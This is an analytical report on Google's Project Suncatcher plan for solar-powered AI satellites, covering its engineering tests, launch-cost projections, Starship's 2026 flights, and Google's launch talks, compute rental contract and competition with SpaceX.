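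The paper's solution is to put the satellites closer together. A laser beam spreads as it travels, so the power that reaches the receiver falls with the square of the distance. With a 5-watt laser and 10-centimeter telescopes, a satellite 5,000 kilometers away receives at most 1.6 microwatts. Standard data center equipment can send 24 wavelengths of light at once, totaling 9.6 terabits a second, but it needs to receive about 240 microwatts, 150 times as much. The satellites have to be about 12 times closer (the square root of 150), or at most roughly 400 kilometers apart. The paper puts the limit at about 300 kilometers.

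Google's example is far tighter than that, with 81 satellites within a radius of one kilometer and neighbors 100 to 200 meters apart. At this range, several small telescopes, each with its own beam, fit in the space of one large one. Four beams work at up to 1.25 kilometers and 16 at up to 320 meters, so a tight cluster allows much faster links than the design needs at first.

The satellites would need little thrust to stay in formation. They all take the same time to orbit the Earth, but each follows a slightly different path, so it moves around the center of the cluster and returns to its starting position once per orbit. The Earth's bulge at the equator slowly distorts this pattern. The engineers calculated that slightly adjusting the cluster's shape would limit the drift to 3 meters per second a year for each kilometer from the center, which thrusters can easily correct.

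Heat pipes would carry heat from the chips to radiators. A surface at 60°C radiates at most about 700 watts per square meter, so a satellite with 28 kilowatts of power, the paper's estimate for a recent Starlink, would need at least 20 square meters of radiator that emits from both sides. In practice it would need somewhat more, because radiators also absorb heat from the Sun and the Earth. The same satellite has about 105 square meters of solar panels, so finding room for radiators is easier than keeping them light and getting heat out of small, high-power chips without pumps that might fail.

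### The radiation and laser tests

Google tested its Trillium TPU, together with the server that runs it, in a 67-million-electronvolt proton beam from a cyclotron at the University of California, Davis. The engineers aimed the beam at the chip from below, because the main heat sink would have blocked it from above, and ran memory tests, calculations and an AI model during the exposure.

They expect a chip in this orbit, behind shielding equivalent to 10 millimeters of aluminum, to absorb about 150 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation) a year, or 750 over a five-year mission. The memory was the most sensitive part and began to show irregularities at 2,000 rads, almost three times the mission dose. Everything else kept working up to 15,000 rads, the highest dose they tried on a single chip.

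Temporary errors are a greater concern than permanent damage, because the chip can produce a wrong result with no warning. These errors happened about once per 17 rads of radiation, which would mean about nine a year for each chip in orbit. If the chip runs a model once a second, roughly one run in 3 million would give a wrong result. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues consider that rate probably acceptable for answering questions.

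The researchers left the effect on training for further study. During training, an error in one chip can spread to the others. If each of the 81 satellites carried 36 chips, the cluster would have a silent error about every 20 minutes. Memory errors that the chip detected but could not correct were less frequent, at one per 44 rads, or about one an hour for the same cluster, but each one stopped the test. These errors would make training in orbit less efficient but wouldn't rule it out, because training software can save its progress and restart, and silent errors also occur on the ground.

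The proton test also covered only part of the radiation in orbit. Cosmic rays include heavier atomic nuclei, which are rarer but deposit much more energy when they hit a chip.

The laser test was more basic. The engineers sent 800 gigabits a second in each direction through a short stretch of open air, using off-the-shelf parts on a laboratory bench. That is as much as two of the 24 planned wavelengths would carry. The test showed that the equipment can work without a fiber, but it didn't show that two moving satellites can keep their beams on target. The engineers calculated that a 5-kilometer link needs an aiming accuracy of about one microradian, which is 5 millimeters at that distance. They say satellite lasers already aim this accurately over thousands of kilometers.

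### The satellites built with Planet Labs

Google's first prototype has been in orbit since 1 October 2026. It flew on a SpaceX Falcon 9 from Vandenberg in California, on a shared flight called Transporter-18, as Rojas reported in *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite* (2026). Planet Labs, the satellite company that bought Google's imaging business in 2017, built the satellite with Google and operates it. It is the size of a refrigerator and carries four TPUs. Google hopes to run it for a year.

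At the end of October, Google received the satellite's first AI output, a haiku (quoted in Stanciuc, *Google's Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 in orbit and writes a haiku*, 2026). Google called it the first AI response from "a data center class TPU in orbit" (Beals, *We've received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*, 2026). The claim is limited to TPUs because a startup, Starcloud, had already run a Google model in orbit on an Nvidia chip launched in November 2025.

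The chips can run for only 15 minutes at a time before heat becomes a problem. Travis Beals, who leads the project, described the mission as "a very minimal test" in NPR's *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (2026). One satellite also can't test the laser links or the formation flying the design depends on.

Google originally planned to start with two prototype satellites, which Planet announced in 2025 it would deploy by early 2027. They would fly in tandem with a fast link between them. De Selding reports in *Dazzled by the vision of 1000s of satellites for orbital data centers* that they were to use Planet's new Owl satellite design with larger solar panels. Google now plans to launch two more satellites in 2027 to test the link, so the October satellite seems to be in addition to the original pair. Rojas did not name a rocket for the 2027 launch.

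### How Google arrived at $200 per kilogram

Google's engineers compared the cost of launching a power supply into orbit with the cost of buying electricity on the ground. Data centers in the United States pay $0.06 to $0.25 per kilowatt-hour and use some extra power for cooling and other overhead. The electricity for one kilowatt of computing therefore costs about $570 to $3,000 a year.

In orbit, sunlight is free but someone has to launch the satellite that collects it. The engineers used the recent Starlink as their model. It weighs 575 kilograms, produces an estimated 28 kilowatts and lasts five years. At $200 per kilogram, the launch cost is:

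575 kg ÷ 28 kW × $200 ÷ 5 years = about $820 per kilowatt per year

The paper gives $810, presumably because it rounds the power figure differently. Both figures are near the low end of electricity costs on the ground.

The $200 figure is a round number that SpaceX and others often use, and the actual break-even price depends on where the competing data center is. It is about $140 per kilogram against the cheapest electricity in the range and $730 against the most expensive. The satellite's design matters at least as much. At $200 per kilogram, the paper's figure for a OneWeb satellite, which is much heavier for the power it produces, is $7,500 per kilowatt per year, more than any data center in the comparison pays for electricity.

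Matching the one gigawatt of SpaceX's Memphis data center complexes would take about 36,000 Starlink-type satellites, weighing 20,500 tons in total. Launching them would cost about $4 billion at $200 per kilogram, or $67 billion at today's Falcon 9 price, and the owner would have to replace them every five years.

### The learning curve and 1,800 Starship flights

Many products get cheaper by a steady percentage each time total production doubles. Economists call this a learning curve, and solar panels have followed one for more than 40 years. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found that SpaceX's lowest price per kilogram had fallen by about 20% each time the total mass it had launched doubled.

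They started from the introduction of the Falcon Heavy, when the price was about $1,800 per kilogram and SpaceX had launched about 400 tons. Getting to $200 means cutting the price to a ninth. At 20% per doubling, that takes about 9.85 doublings, which multiply the mass by roughly 920:

400 tons × 920 = about 370,000 tons

If each Starship carries 200 tons, this is a little over 1,800 flights, or about 180 a year for ten years. With only 104,000 tons, the price would still fall to about $300, and launch would cost $1,200 per kilowatt per year.

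The flight rate is not absurd for SpaceX, whose Falcon 9 had already flown 110 times in 2026 by the day it launched Google's prototype, according to Next Spaceflight, a launch-tracking site. But Starship is a much bigger rocket, and 370,000 tons is 50 times what SpaceX had put into orbit by March 2026.

The projection is also very sensitive to the learning rate, which the engineers estimated at between 18% and 24%, depending on which prices and starting point they used. With the same starting point, a 24% rate would require about 500 Starship flights, while an 18% rate would require 4,300.

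A bigger weakness is that prices have not followed the curve since the Falcon Heavy. SpaceX has gone from 400 tons launched to about 7,400. After those slightly more than four doublings, the curve predicts a price of about $700 per kilogram today, but Falcon 9 still costs more than four times that. Most of the earlier drop came when SpaceX introduced the Falcon 9 and then the Falcon Heavy. Another large drop probably depends on Starship working as planned, since launching more tons on the existing rockets is unlikely to produce one.

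The engineers also doubt that launches will grow this fast unless companies other than SpaceX want to launch large constellations, and they name AI in space as a possible source of that demand. This makes the reasoning partly circular, because Google would need cheap launches to build Suncatcher, and launches would get cheap partly because projects like Suncatcher were buying them.

The engineers also estimated the price from Starship's planned specifications, without assuming a learning curve. A launch would cost SpaceX about $460 per kilogram if it threw the rocket away each time, at most $60 if it used each part ten times, and at most $15 if it used each part 100 times. Fuel alone would cost about $8 per kilogram. SpaceX would charge customers more than its cost. At a profit margin of 75%, the highest estimate for its current launches, a cost of $60 would mean a price of $240.

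For Google, this margin matters as much as the technology. SpaceX can launch its own AI satellites at cost, while Google has to pay the market price. In the example above, the difference is about $740 per kilowatt per year, which is more than the cheapest electricity on the ground costs. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues attribute SpaceX's margins to its near-monopoly and expect competitors such as Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, to reduce them.

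### Launch prices and Starship's progress in 2026

The table compares current prices with Google's target. The last column applies each price to the Starlink-type satellite.

| Launch | Price | Mass to orbit | Price per kilogram | Launch cost per kilowatt per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small satellite on a shared Falcon 9 | $350,000 | 50 kg | $7,000 | $28,700 |
| Whole Falcon 9 | $74 million | 22,800 kg | $3,200 | $13,300 |
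| New Glenn | $68–110 million | 45,000 kg | $1,500–2,400 | $6,200–10,000 |
| Starship, ten uses and 75% margin (projected) | – | – | $240 | $990 |
| Google's target | – | – | $200 | $820 |

The Falcon 9 prices come from Next Spaceflight and are based on a full rocket. A Falcon 9 carries less when it saves fuel to land its first stage, so real prices per kilogram are somewhat higher. Google's figure for a reusable Falcon 9 is $3,600 per kilogram.

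The capacity of New Glenn, Blue Origin's large rocket, comes from Luxembourg Space Agency's *Blue Origin*, and its price range comes from Wikipedia's *New Glenn*. It looks cheaper than Falcon 9 but has flown much less, and an explosion damaged its launch pad in 2026. Customers are still ordering it. Wall's *Rocket megadeal* (2026) reports that Amazon bought 120 launches in December for its internet satellites.

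Google has chosen New Glenn for its first large Suncatcher launch (Beals, *We’re partnering with Blue Origin on our first heavy-lift Project Suncatcher launch*, 2026). The flight is planned for the first quarter of 2029, and each satellite should have about as much computing capacity as a data center rack, according to EconoTimes' *Google Selects Blue Origin for 2029 Orbital AI Satellite Launch* (2026).

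Starship reached orbit for the first time on 28 September 2026, on its 14th flight. One of the upper stage's six engines shut down early, and SpaceX's commentator announced that the ship would stay on a suborbital path (Foust, *Starship (finally) reaches orbit*, 2026). Controllers then decided to continue to orbit, and the ship released 26 Starlink satellites, its first useful payload. The booster came down in the Gulf of Mexico, where SpaceX deliberately destroyed it (David, *SpaceX Report*, 2026).

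The next flight, on 13 and 14 November, released another 26 satellites. After more than 22 hours, the ship returned to Texas, where the launch tower caught it with its mechanical arms. Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test, spacecraft caught by launch tower* (2026) reported that SpaceX had hoped to catch both stages on a single flight for the first time. But the booster ran low on fuel during its return and landed in the sea.

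By mid-November, Starship had made two flights with a useful payload, but SpaceX had not yet recovered both stages from one flight. Catching the ship was important because Google's low estimates assume that SpaceX can use every part at least ten times. SpaceX still has to show that it can fly the same hardware again quickly and with few repairs.

### Objections and Google's replies

The cost comparison covers launch and electricity but not the cost of building the satellites, which have to replace a data center's building, power equipment and cooling. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues acknowledge that it is not a full economic analysis. They exclude the price of chips because both kinds of data center need them, which is reasonable only if the chips are equally productive in both places.

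They probably won't be at first. Chips cost far more than the electricity they use, so idle chips quickly cancel any saving on power. Suppose the chips and servers cost $30,000 per kilowatt and last five years, which works out to $6,000 per kilowatt a year. Losing a tenth of their output to overheating, crashes or failures would cost $600 per kilowatt a year, as much as a year of the cheapest electricity on the ground.

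Repairs make this worse. Brandon Lucia, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told NPR that orbit multiplies the cost and complexity of upkeep by 10 or even 100. Google's simplest answer is to launch spare chips, but spares add weight and cost money while they sit unused. But Lucia also said researchers had already proved much of the technology.

Beals told NPR that the cooling radiators are among the heaviest parts of the prototype and that his team is looking for more efficient designs. Google's engineers eventually want to combine chips, radiators and solar panels in a single light structure, much as phone makers put most of a computer on one chip. The lower weight could reduce launch costs even if rocket prices stopped falling, but the combined design is still only an idea.

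The connection to the ground is another bottleneck. The fastest laser link from low orbit that the paper cites, a NASA experiment, reached 200 gigabits a second in 2023, a fiftieth of what Google wants between neighboring satellites. Clouds and turbulence also interfere with lasers. A link that fast is probably enough for chatbots, whose questions and answers are small, but less suitable for work that moves huge data sets. Google plans to use radio for the ground link in a pilot system.

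Orbital data centers would also pollute. NPR noted that rockets burn carbon-based fuel and that old satellites may release pollutants when they burn up in the atmosphere. Because each satellite would last five years, launches and burn-ups would happen continually.

Beals thinks it will take more than five years for data centers in orbit to become cheaper than those on the ground. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, has said that orbital data centers will seem more normal in "a decade or so", as quoted in ISS Tracker's *Planet bets on orbital data centers in partnership with Google*. On that timetable, Google needs only a few launches before 2030, and it can buy those from more than one company. It would need Starship, or something equally cheap, to build a full-size system in the 2030s.

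## What did the companies discuss in May 2026, and what have they signed since?

In May 2026, Google and SpaceX discussed launches for Project Suncatcher. By early December, they had not announced a contract from those talks. SpaceX carried one Google prototype on a shared flight in October, and in November Google gave its first large launch to Blue Origin.

The main agreement the two companies have signed is for computers on the ground. Under the contract of 5 June, Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month to use about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs. That comes to about $30.4 billion if the contract runs until June 2029, but either company can end it much sooner.

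### The Journal's report and Google's confirmation

On 12 May, the Wall Street Journal reported that Google was in talks with SpaceX about a rocket-launch deal, citing unnamed people familiar with the discussions. One of them said Google was also talking to other launch companies. SpaceX did not respond to the Journal's request for comment, according to the version of the story in To Vima.

Google confirmed the same day that it had been discussing future Suncatcher launches with SpaceX and others, Babu and Singh (2026) reported for Reuters in *Google in talks with SpaceX for Suncatcher orbital data center project*. The Journal had only one source for the involvement of other companies, so Google's statement is much stronger evidence of it. But Google did not say that a deal was close. SpaceX did not immediately respond to Reuters either.

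Neither story gave a price or a number of launches, or named a rocket. The rocket would have been the most informative detail, because a Falcon 9 could carry a few prototypes right away, whereas Google's cost estimates for a full-size system depend on Starship or something equally cheap. In May, Starship had not yet reached orbit.

Bloomberg described the talks more narrowly than the Journal, which had presented a launch deal as part of an expansion of Google's efforts. In a June story that The Straits Times carried, Bloomberg cited a person familiar with the matter who had said in May that the companies were discussing launching Google's "test products" for orbital data centers.

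If the companies were discussing only test satellites, the October flight may be what they agreed on. If they were also discussing larger launches, SpaceX has so far lost those to Blue Origin.

Some evidence supports each version. Google's only announced launch plan in May was for two prototypes by early 2027, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had said the company would begin with "tiny racks of machines" and scale up from there. On the other hand, a customer with one small satellite can book a place on a shared Falcon 9 without negotiating a special deal, and Google ordered a whole heavy rocket six months later. Companies usually discuss such an order for months before signing. The talks probably covered both kinds of launch, but neither company has confirmed this.

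### A shared flight with SpaceX and a whole rocket from Blue Origin

It is unclear whether the prototype's flight on a Falcon 9 in October had anything to do with the May talks. Planet Labs, which operates the satellite, may have booked the flight.

The flight was a small purchase. SpaceX charges $7,000 per kilogram for small satellites on shared flights, so even a half-ton satellite would cost $3.5 million to launch.

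Google and Blue Origin announced a more substantial agreement on 19 November. Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket will carry several satellites, according to The Express Tribune's *Google picks Bezos' Blue Origin to launch AI computing satellites in 2029* (2026), a Reuters story. EconoTimes reported that Blue Origin did not disclose the number of satellites or the value of the deal. At a normal New Glenn price, the launch would cost Google roughly $70 million to $110 million.

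There were safer choices than Blue Origin. The explosion that damaged New Glenn's launch pad happened in late May, about two weeks after the Journal's story, and The Express Tribune also mentioned delays. But Google does not need the rocket until the first quarter of 2029, which gives Blue Origin more than two years to recover.

Google called this its "first" heavy-lift launch, so it presumably expects to buy more, and neither company has described the agreement as exclusive. SpaceX could still win later launches, and it could also carry the two satellites that Google plans to launch in 2027, for which no rocket has been named.

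As of early December 2026, no contract for SpaceX to launch Suncatcher satellites is publicly known, apart from whatever booking covered the October flight. No other launch company has publicly said it bid for the work.

Google and SpaceX could have signed a contract without announcing it. SpaceX has had to report major agreements to investors since its IPO, but one Falcon 9 launch at the list price of $74 million equals about 0.4% of its 2025 revenue. SpaceX could probably sign several such contracts without having to disclose each one.

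### The terms of the compute contract

SpaceX and Google signed the compute contract on 5 June, three and a half weeks after the story about the launch talks and a week before SpaceX's shares began trading. SpaceX disclosed it the same day in a free writing prospectus, according to *SpaceX, Adding It Up* in the newsletter capefearadvisors. A company selling shares can use such a document to give investors information beyond the main prospectus.

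The contract, formally a Cloud Service Agreement, gives Google access to about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs in SpaceX's data centers, along with ordinary processors, memory and related equipment. SpaceX was to bring the chips into service gradually through September, while Google paid a reduced fee. The full fee applies from October 2026 through June 2029:

33 months × $920 million = $30.36 billion

*SpaceX lands Google AI compute deal after Anthropic pact ahead of IPO* (Babu, 2026) describes how the contract can end. SpaceX had until 30 September to provide all the chips, plus a one-month grace period. If SpaceX still fell short, Google could end the contract at once or keep the chips it had and pay proportionally less. After 31 December 2026, either company can end the contract for any reason with 90 days' notice. Google keeps ownership of its AI models and data, which matters because they run on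 a competitor's machines.

The notice period makes the $30.4 billion total much less certain than the headlines implied. If Google gave notice on 1 January 2027, the contract would end around 1 April, after six months at the full fee. Google would have paid about $5.5 billion plus the reduced fees for the summer, which is less than a fifth of the total.

SpaceX can leave on the same terms. If it needed the chips to train Grok, or if another customer offered more, Google could lose the capacity three months later.

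The fee is about $8,400 per GPU per month, or $11.50 an hour. Over the full term, Google would pay $276,000 per GPU, several times the price of a high-end Nvidia chip. The fee also covers the rest of the computer, the building, the electricity and the staff, but Google is still evidently paying a lot to get the chips quickly and be able to return them.

The compute contract is also far bigger than any launch Google has bought. The fee is $11.0 billion for a full year, almost as much as Starlink's 2025 revenue. At that rate, Google pays SpaceX the price of a New Glenn flight every two to four days. Payments of this size are relevant to whether Google executive Donald Harrison still counts as an independent director of SpaceX.

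### Errors in reports of the contract

Some reports date the start of the payments a year too early. The Straits Times gives it as October 2025, eight months before the companies signed. Its text came from Bloomberg, but Bloomberg's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026) gives the start as "October this year". An October 2025 start is also inconsistent with the total, because 45 months of payments would come to $41.4 billion, and both versions of the story give about $30 billion.

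Tesla North's *SpaceX Signs Massive $920 Million Monthly Cloud Deal With Google For AI* (2026) and Asianet Newsable wrongly attribute news of the contract to an amendment to SpaceX's registration statement. SpaceX filed that amendment on 3 June and did not sign the contract until 5 June.

The confusion probably comes from the standard opening of SpaceX's free writing prospectuses. SpaceX's *Free Writing Prospectus* (2026) for UK retail investors, for example, begins with a statement that the company filed Amendment No. 2 on 3 June. If the document about Google began the same way, a hurried reader could easily have mistaken the amendment for the source of the news.

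Asianet Newsable also gives the contract's value as $29.4 billion, which is the fee for 32 months instead of 33. Chowdhry made a more serious error in *SpaceX*, writing that either side can leave with 90 days' notice "after the first year". A one-year minimum would commit Google to at least $11 billion, twice what the contract actually requires.

### Why Google rents chips from a competitor

Google is an unlikely customer for SpaceX's compute because it designs its own AI chips and operates some of the world's largest data centers. *Google will pay SpaceX $920M per month for compute* (2026), a TechCrunch story, cites some estimates that Google is the largest single owner of AI computing capacity in the world. Alphabet had already committed more than $180 billion to capital projects for 2026 and expected to spend significantly more in 2027.

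Google's explanation is that demand for Gemini Enterprise, its platform for AI agents, was even higher than expected and had grown faster than it could build capacity. A spokesperson for its cloud division called the contract "short-term" and said it would provide the platform's customers with "bridge capacity", which a company rents until its own is ready.

Alphabet's accounts support this explanation. The Straits Times reported that Google Cloud's backlog, the contracted work it has not yet recorded as revenue, had nearly doubled in one quarter to more than $460 billion. Google needed capacity soon to turn those orders into revenue. A new data center can take years to build, while SpaceX already had chips in buildings with power.

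The contract can last 33 months, which makes "short-term" a strange description, but the notice period lets Google leave in the spring of 2027 if its own data centers are ready by then. Google may also have wanted to reassure investors that it was not giving up on its own chips. The rented capacity is small by Google's standards, since a year of it costs between 5% and 6% of the capital spending Alphabet planned for 2026 as of July.

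The contract's published terms do not cover rockets or satellites. Google did not mention orbital computing when it explained the contract, and it described an immediate need, while its first large Suncatcher launch is more than two years away. The companies may have discussed the contract and orbital launches in the same weeks, but no public evidence shows that they made one depend on the other.

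### Whether SpaceX delivered on time

Neither company has publicly confirmed that all 110,000 chips were available by 30 September, but indirect evidence suggests that SpaceX delivered most or all of them.

SpaceX reported its third-quarter results on 20 October. AI revenue reached $7.6 billion, more than Starlink's and more than double the AI segment's revenue for all of 2025. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, attributed the increase to sources including computing leases, the acquisition of the AI coding company Cursor and the reported deals with Anthropic and Google.

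These results provide little information about Google's chips. The quarter ended on the day of the deadline, so it included only Google's reduced fees, and SpaceX did not disclose their amount. At its full rate, Anthropic alone would have accounted for $3.75 billion, about half of the segment's revenue. The fourth-quarter results will be more informative, because Google's full fee would total $2.76 billion over those three months.

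The grace period expired at the end of October, and there has been no report that Google ended the contract or reduced its payments. *Musk says Google wants more SpaceX computing power* (Popa, 29 November 2026) states that Google "already pays" SpaceX $920 million a month. If that is accurate, SpaceX delivered in full, since Google would otherwise have been entitled to a reduction. But Popa did not discuss delivery and may have taken the amount from the June filing.

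### Anthropic's contract with SpaceX

Google was the second large AI developer to rent chips from SpaceX. The first was Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and signed its agreements on 3 May. Anthropic had been short of computing capacity, and it raised its customers' usage limits the day it announced the deal.

| | Anthropic | Google |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signed | 3 May 2026 | 5 June 2026 |
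| Nvidia GPUs | More than 220,000 | About 110,000 |
| Full monthly fee | $1.25 billion | $920 million |
| Total over the full term | Nearly $45 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Early exit | 90 days' notice | 90 days' notice, after 31 December 2026 |
| Computing in orbit | Interest in "multiple gigawatts" | None disclosed |

Google pays about 47% more per GPU on these figures. The comparison is rough because SpaceX did not specify which Nvidia models Google would get, and newer models cost more.

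Together, the two customers would pay SpaceX about $26 billion a year, more than the company's total 2025 revenue of $18.7 billion. They also use a large part of its computing capacity. Anthropic's 220,000 chips came with 300 megawatts of power. At the same ratio, Google's chips would need about 150 megawatts, consistent with Bloomberg's estimate of well over 100. The combined total of about 450 megawatts is nearly half of what SpaceX's two Memphis complexes drew when the company filed its prospectus.

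Anthropic also told SpaceX that it was interested in working together on several gigawatts of computing in orbit. Anthropic would use data centers that it developed with SpaceX, making it a possible customer for SpaceX's own orbital business, for which SpaceX has asked a federal regulator for permission to launch up to a million satellites. Google wants to build its own satellites and would pay SpaceX only to launch them, so it would be competing with that business.

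Anthropic has expressed interest but has not placed an order, and no price or date has been given. Two gigawatts in orbit would take about 41,000 tons of satellites, even if they weighed as little per unit of power as the recent Starlink satellite. That is more than five times the total mass SpaceX had launched by March 2026. Like Google, Anthropic has committed money only to computing on the ground.

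Alphabet owns shares in both SpaceX and Anthropic, which pays SpaceX under this contract. Google also competes with both companies in AI models.

### Musk's statement that Google wants more

On 28 November, Musk wrote on X that Google "has expressed interest in renting more compute from us". He was replying to a user who had compared Google and Anthropic as customers, and he added that he was not sure which would buy more. He gave no amount, price or date.

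Google has not confirmed this. Popa reported in The Next Web that Google did not respond to a request for comment that Bloomberg sent outside business hours. The Next Web could not independently confirm that the companies were negotiating.

Musk has an obvious reason to advertise demand for SpaceX's data centers, especially a month before both companies gain the right to give notice. His claim is still plausible. Google Cloud's revenue doubled in the year to the third quarter, so the shortage that led Google to SpaceX in June may well have continued. But "expressed interest" could mean anything from a casual question to a draft contract.

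## Where do Google and SpaceX compete?

Google and SpaceX compete in AI models, advertising and internet access, and both rent computers to other AI developers. Google is much larger in all of these except internet access, where Starlink is far ahead and Alphabet is giving up control of its fiber network. Neither company has a working business in orbital computing yet, but in November 2026 SpaceX got permission to launch up to a million AI satellites. The rivalry in orbital computing matters most for the launch talks, because SpaceX would be launching a competitor's satellites.

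### AI models and advertising

In its prospectus, SpaceX lists "OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft" among its key competitors in AI. It also counts search engines and online advertising platforms, Google's main business, as competitors. X sells advertising, and SpaceX is considering putting ads in the Grok app too.

Grok has far fewer users than Gemini. About 117 million people used Grok's features in March 2026, including those who used them inside X. That was 31% more than three months earlier and about a fifth of everyone who used X or Grok. Sundar Pichai said in February that the Gemini app had more than 750 million monthly users, which excludes people who only see Gemini's answers in Google Search.

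The gap is wider in advertising, where Google brings in hundreds of billions of dollars a year. SpaceX's whole AI segment, which includes X, had revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025.

SpaceX's main evidence for Grok's quality is its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions written by experts. SpaceX claims that Grok reached the level of the leading models within two years of its first release, faster than other developers reported. Reaching that level faster doesn't show that Grok is better than Gemini. The test also no longer separates the best models well, since several were answering more than 90% of the questions correctly by the end of 2025.

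Unlike Gemini, Grok has direct access to the roughly 350 million posts that people write on X each day, which helps most with questions about current events. Google can offer Gemini to people who already use Search, Android phones or its office software, and that is probably a bigger advantage.

### Internet access

SpaceX names Google Fiber, now called GFiber, as a competitor of Starlink, but Alphabet is giving up control of that business. On 11 March 2026, GFiber (2026) announced that it would merge with Astound Broadband, another American provider. Astound's owner, the investment firm Stonepeak, will control the combined company, and Alphabet will keep a minority stake.

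The company formed by the merger of GFiber and Astound will have networks that pass 7.1 million homes and businesses, according to Fierce Network's *GFiber to merge with Astound after Alphabet sells majority stake*. All of these locations could subscribe, but many don't. Starlink had 12 million subscribers by mid-2026 and added another 1.6 million consumers in the third quarter.

The two services also overlap less than these numbers suggest. Fiber is fast and cheap to run where homes are close together, while Starlink's best customers are in places where companies don't want to lay fiber. SpaceX expects to compete more in suburbs and cities as it launches bigger satellites, but Starlink's median download speed of 225 megabits a second is well below what fiber companies sell.

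The merger was due to close in the last quarter of 2026, and Telecompaper's *Gfiber rolls out brand refresh* (2026) still described the sale as agreed in September. Once the merger closes, Alphabet will own minority stakes in both GFiber and SpaceX, Starlink's parent. The SpaceX stake is likely to be worth far more, so Alphabet should gain overall if Starlink takes customers from GFiber.

### Renting out computing power

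Google Cloud had revenue of about $31 billion in the third quarter of 2026, roughly four times the $7.56 billion from SpaceX's AI segment, which SpaceX now calls "Super Intelligence". Both figures include more than computer rental, since Google Cloud also sells office software and SpaceX's segment includes Grok, X and the coding company Cursor.

SpaceX is growing much faster from a small base. Its AI segment's revenue was $813 million a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). SpaceX has about one gigawatt of computing capacity at its two Colossus complexes and plans to add 400 megawatts in the next phase of Colossus II.

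Google and SpaceX compete directly to supply computing power to some AI developers. Anthropic, for example, uses both Google's TPUs and SpaceX's GPUs. SpaceX rents whole blocks of chips to a few such developers, while Google Cloud also offers databases, storage, security and software to businesses of every size. In its prospectus, SpaceX described itself as a possible future competitor of "hyperscalers", the few companies, including Google, that run the largest clouds. It planned to sell spare capacity to "a limited number" of customers.

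Depending on so few customers is risky. In the second quarter, a single customer accounted for 19.5% of SpaceX's total revenue, or about $1.5 billion, which equals three-fifths of the AI segment's revenue. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* (2026) inferred that the customer was Anthropic. EconoTimes reported that the analyst Craig Moffett thinks SpaceX will need customers outside the technology industry to justify what it is building.

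Google is one of SpaceX's largest computing customers under the June contract, and it uses the chips to serve its own cloud customers. For now, SpaceX earns more from Google Cloud's growth than it is likely to gain by taking business from Google Cloud.

### AI losses and selling to rivals

SpaceX's AI segment lost $6.4 billion in 2025 and another $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, before it had signed up Anthropic or Google. Its losses then shrank quickly.

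| Period | AI revenue | Operating result | Capital spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | $3.2 billion | −$6.4 billion | $12.7 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | $0.8 billion | −$2.5 billion | $7.7 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $2.6 billion | −$1.3 billion | $15.8 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $7.6 billion | About +$1 billion (estimate) | $16.4 billion |

The third-quarter result for SpaceX's AI business is an estimate based on company totals. Gerut reported operating income of $2.79 billion for the company and $2.37 billion for Starlink's segment, which leaves $0.42 billion for rockets and AI together. The rocket business lost roughly $0.6 billion in each of the first two quarters. If it lost about that much again, the AI business made an operating profit of around $1 billion.

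Renting out computers seems to explain most of the improvement. Fortune (2026) credited new cloud contracts with bringing the segment to positive adjusted EBITDA in the second quarter. This measure excludes depreciation of chips and buildings, one of the largest costs of a data center, so the segment could have positive adjusted EBITDA and still lose $1.3 billion.

Capital spending is a separate drain on cash. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that $15.8 billion of the $18.4 billion SpaceX spent in the second quarter went to AI. Over the first nine months of the year, the AI segment spent about $40 billion and had revenue of $10.9 billion. *SpaceX Q3 2026* (Boucher, 2026) reported that SpaceX planned to spend $35 billion to $40 billion across the company in the fourth quarter. Alphabet, a much richer company, spent $51.4 billion in the third quarter.

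SpaceX has a strong reason to rent chips to its rivals, even though this conflicts with its view of the industry. It told investors that "physical infrastructure, not models, will be the primary competitive differentiator" between AI companies. On that view, SpaceX is renting its main advantage to two companies whose models compete with Grok. But chips lose value whether or not anyone uses them, and these customers pay well. Google is paying about $11.50 an hour per chip, though probably for newer chips than the older Nvidia one that SpaceX priced at $3.33 an hour when estimating the size of the rental market. SpaceX can also take the capacity back at short notice.

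The losses are a weaker reason for SpaceX to launch Google's satellites. The list price of a whole Falcon 9 is $74 million, which makes little difference to a company investing almost $20 billion a quarter. SpaceX's record in satellite internet is better evidence that it would sell launches to a rival. It has launched satellites for OneWeb and Amazon, which both compete with Starlink, and it mentions in the prospectus that some of Starlink's rivals are launch customers.

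### The application for a million satellites

SpaceX disclosed its plan for a million orbital data center satellites in January 2026, when it applied to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The FCC assigns the radio frequencies that American satellites use to communicate with the ground. Marcia Smith (2026) reported in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* that the agency approved the application on 25 November. The system, which SpaceX calls Starmind, is in addition to the 42,000 satellites planned for Starlink.

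SpaceX had about 9,600 satellites in March 2026, which it estimated was three-quarters of all active satellites that can maneuver. A million satellites would be almost 80 times that worldwide total.

The FCC set four deadlines:

| Deadline (25 November) | Satellites launched |
| --- | --- |
| 2033 | 1 |
| 2035 | 100,000 |
| 2038 | 500,000 |
| 2040 | 1,000,000 |

The FCC normally gives a company six years to launch half of a constellation and nine to finish it, but SpaceX has 12 and 14. The first deadline is five years after SpaceX hopes to start, so it would not lose its permission even if Starship were long delayed.

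The later deadlines are much harder to meet. If SpaceX only just met the 2038 target, it would have to launch half a million satellites in the final two years, or about 4,800 a week. Its Starlink factory in Redmond, Washington, has been making about 70 a week. SpaceX also expects its satellites to last three to five years, so it would have to replace at least 200,000 a year to keep a million in orbit.

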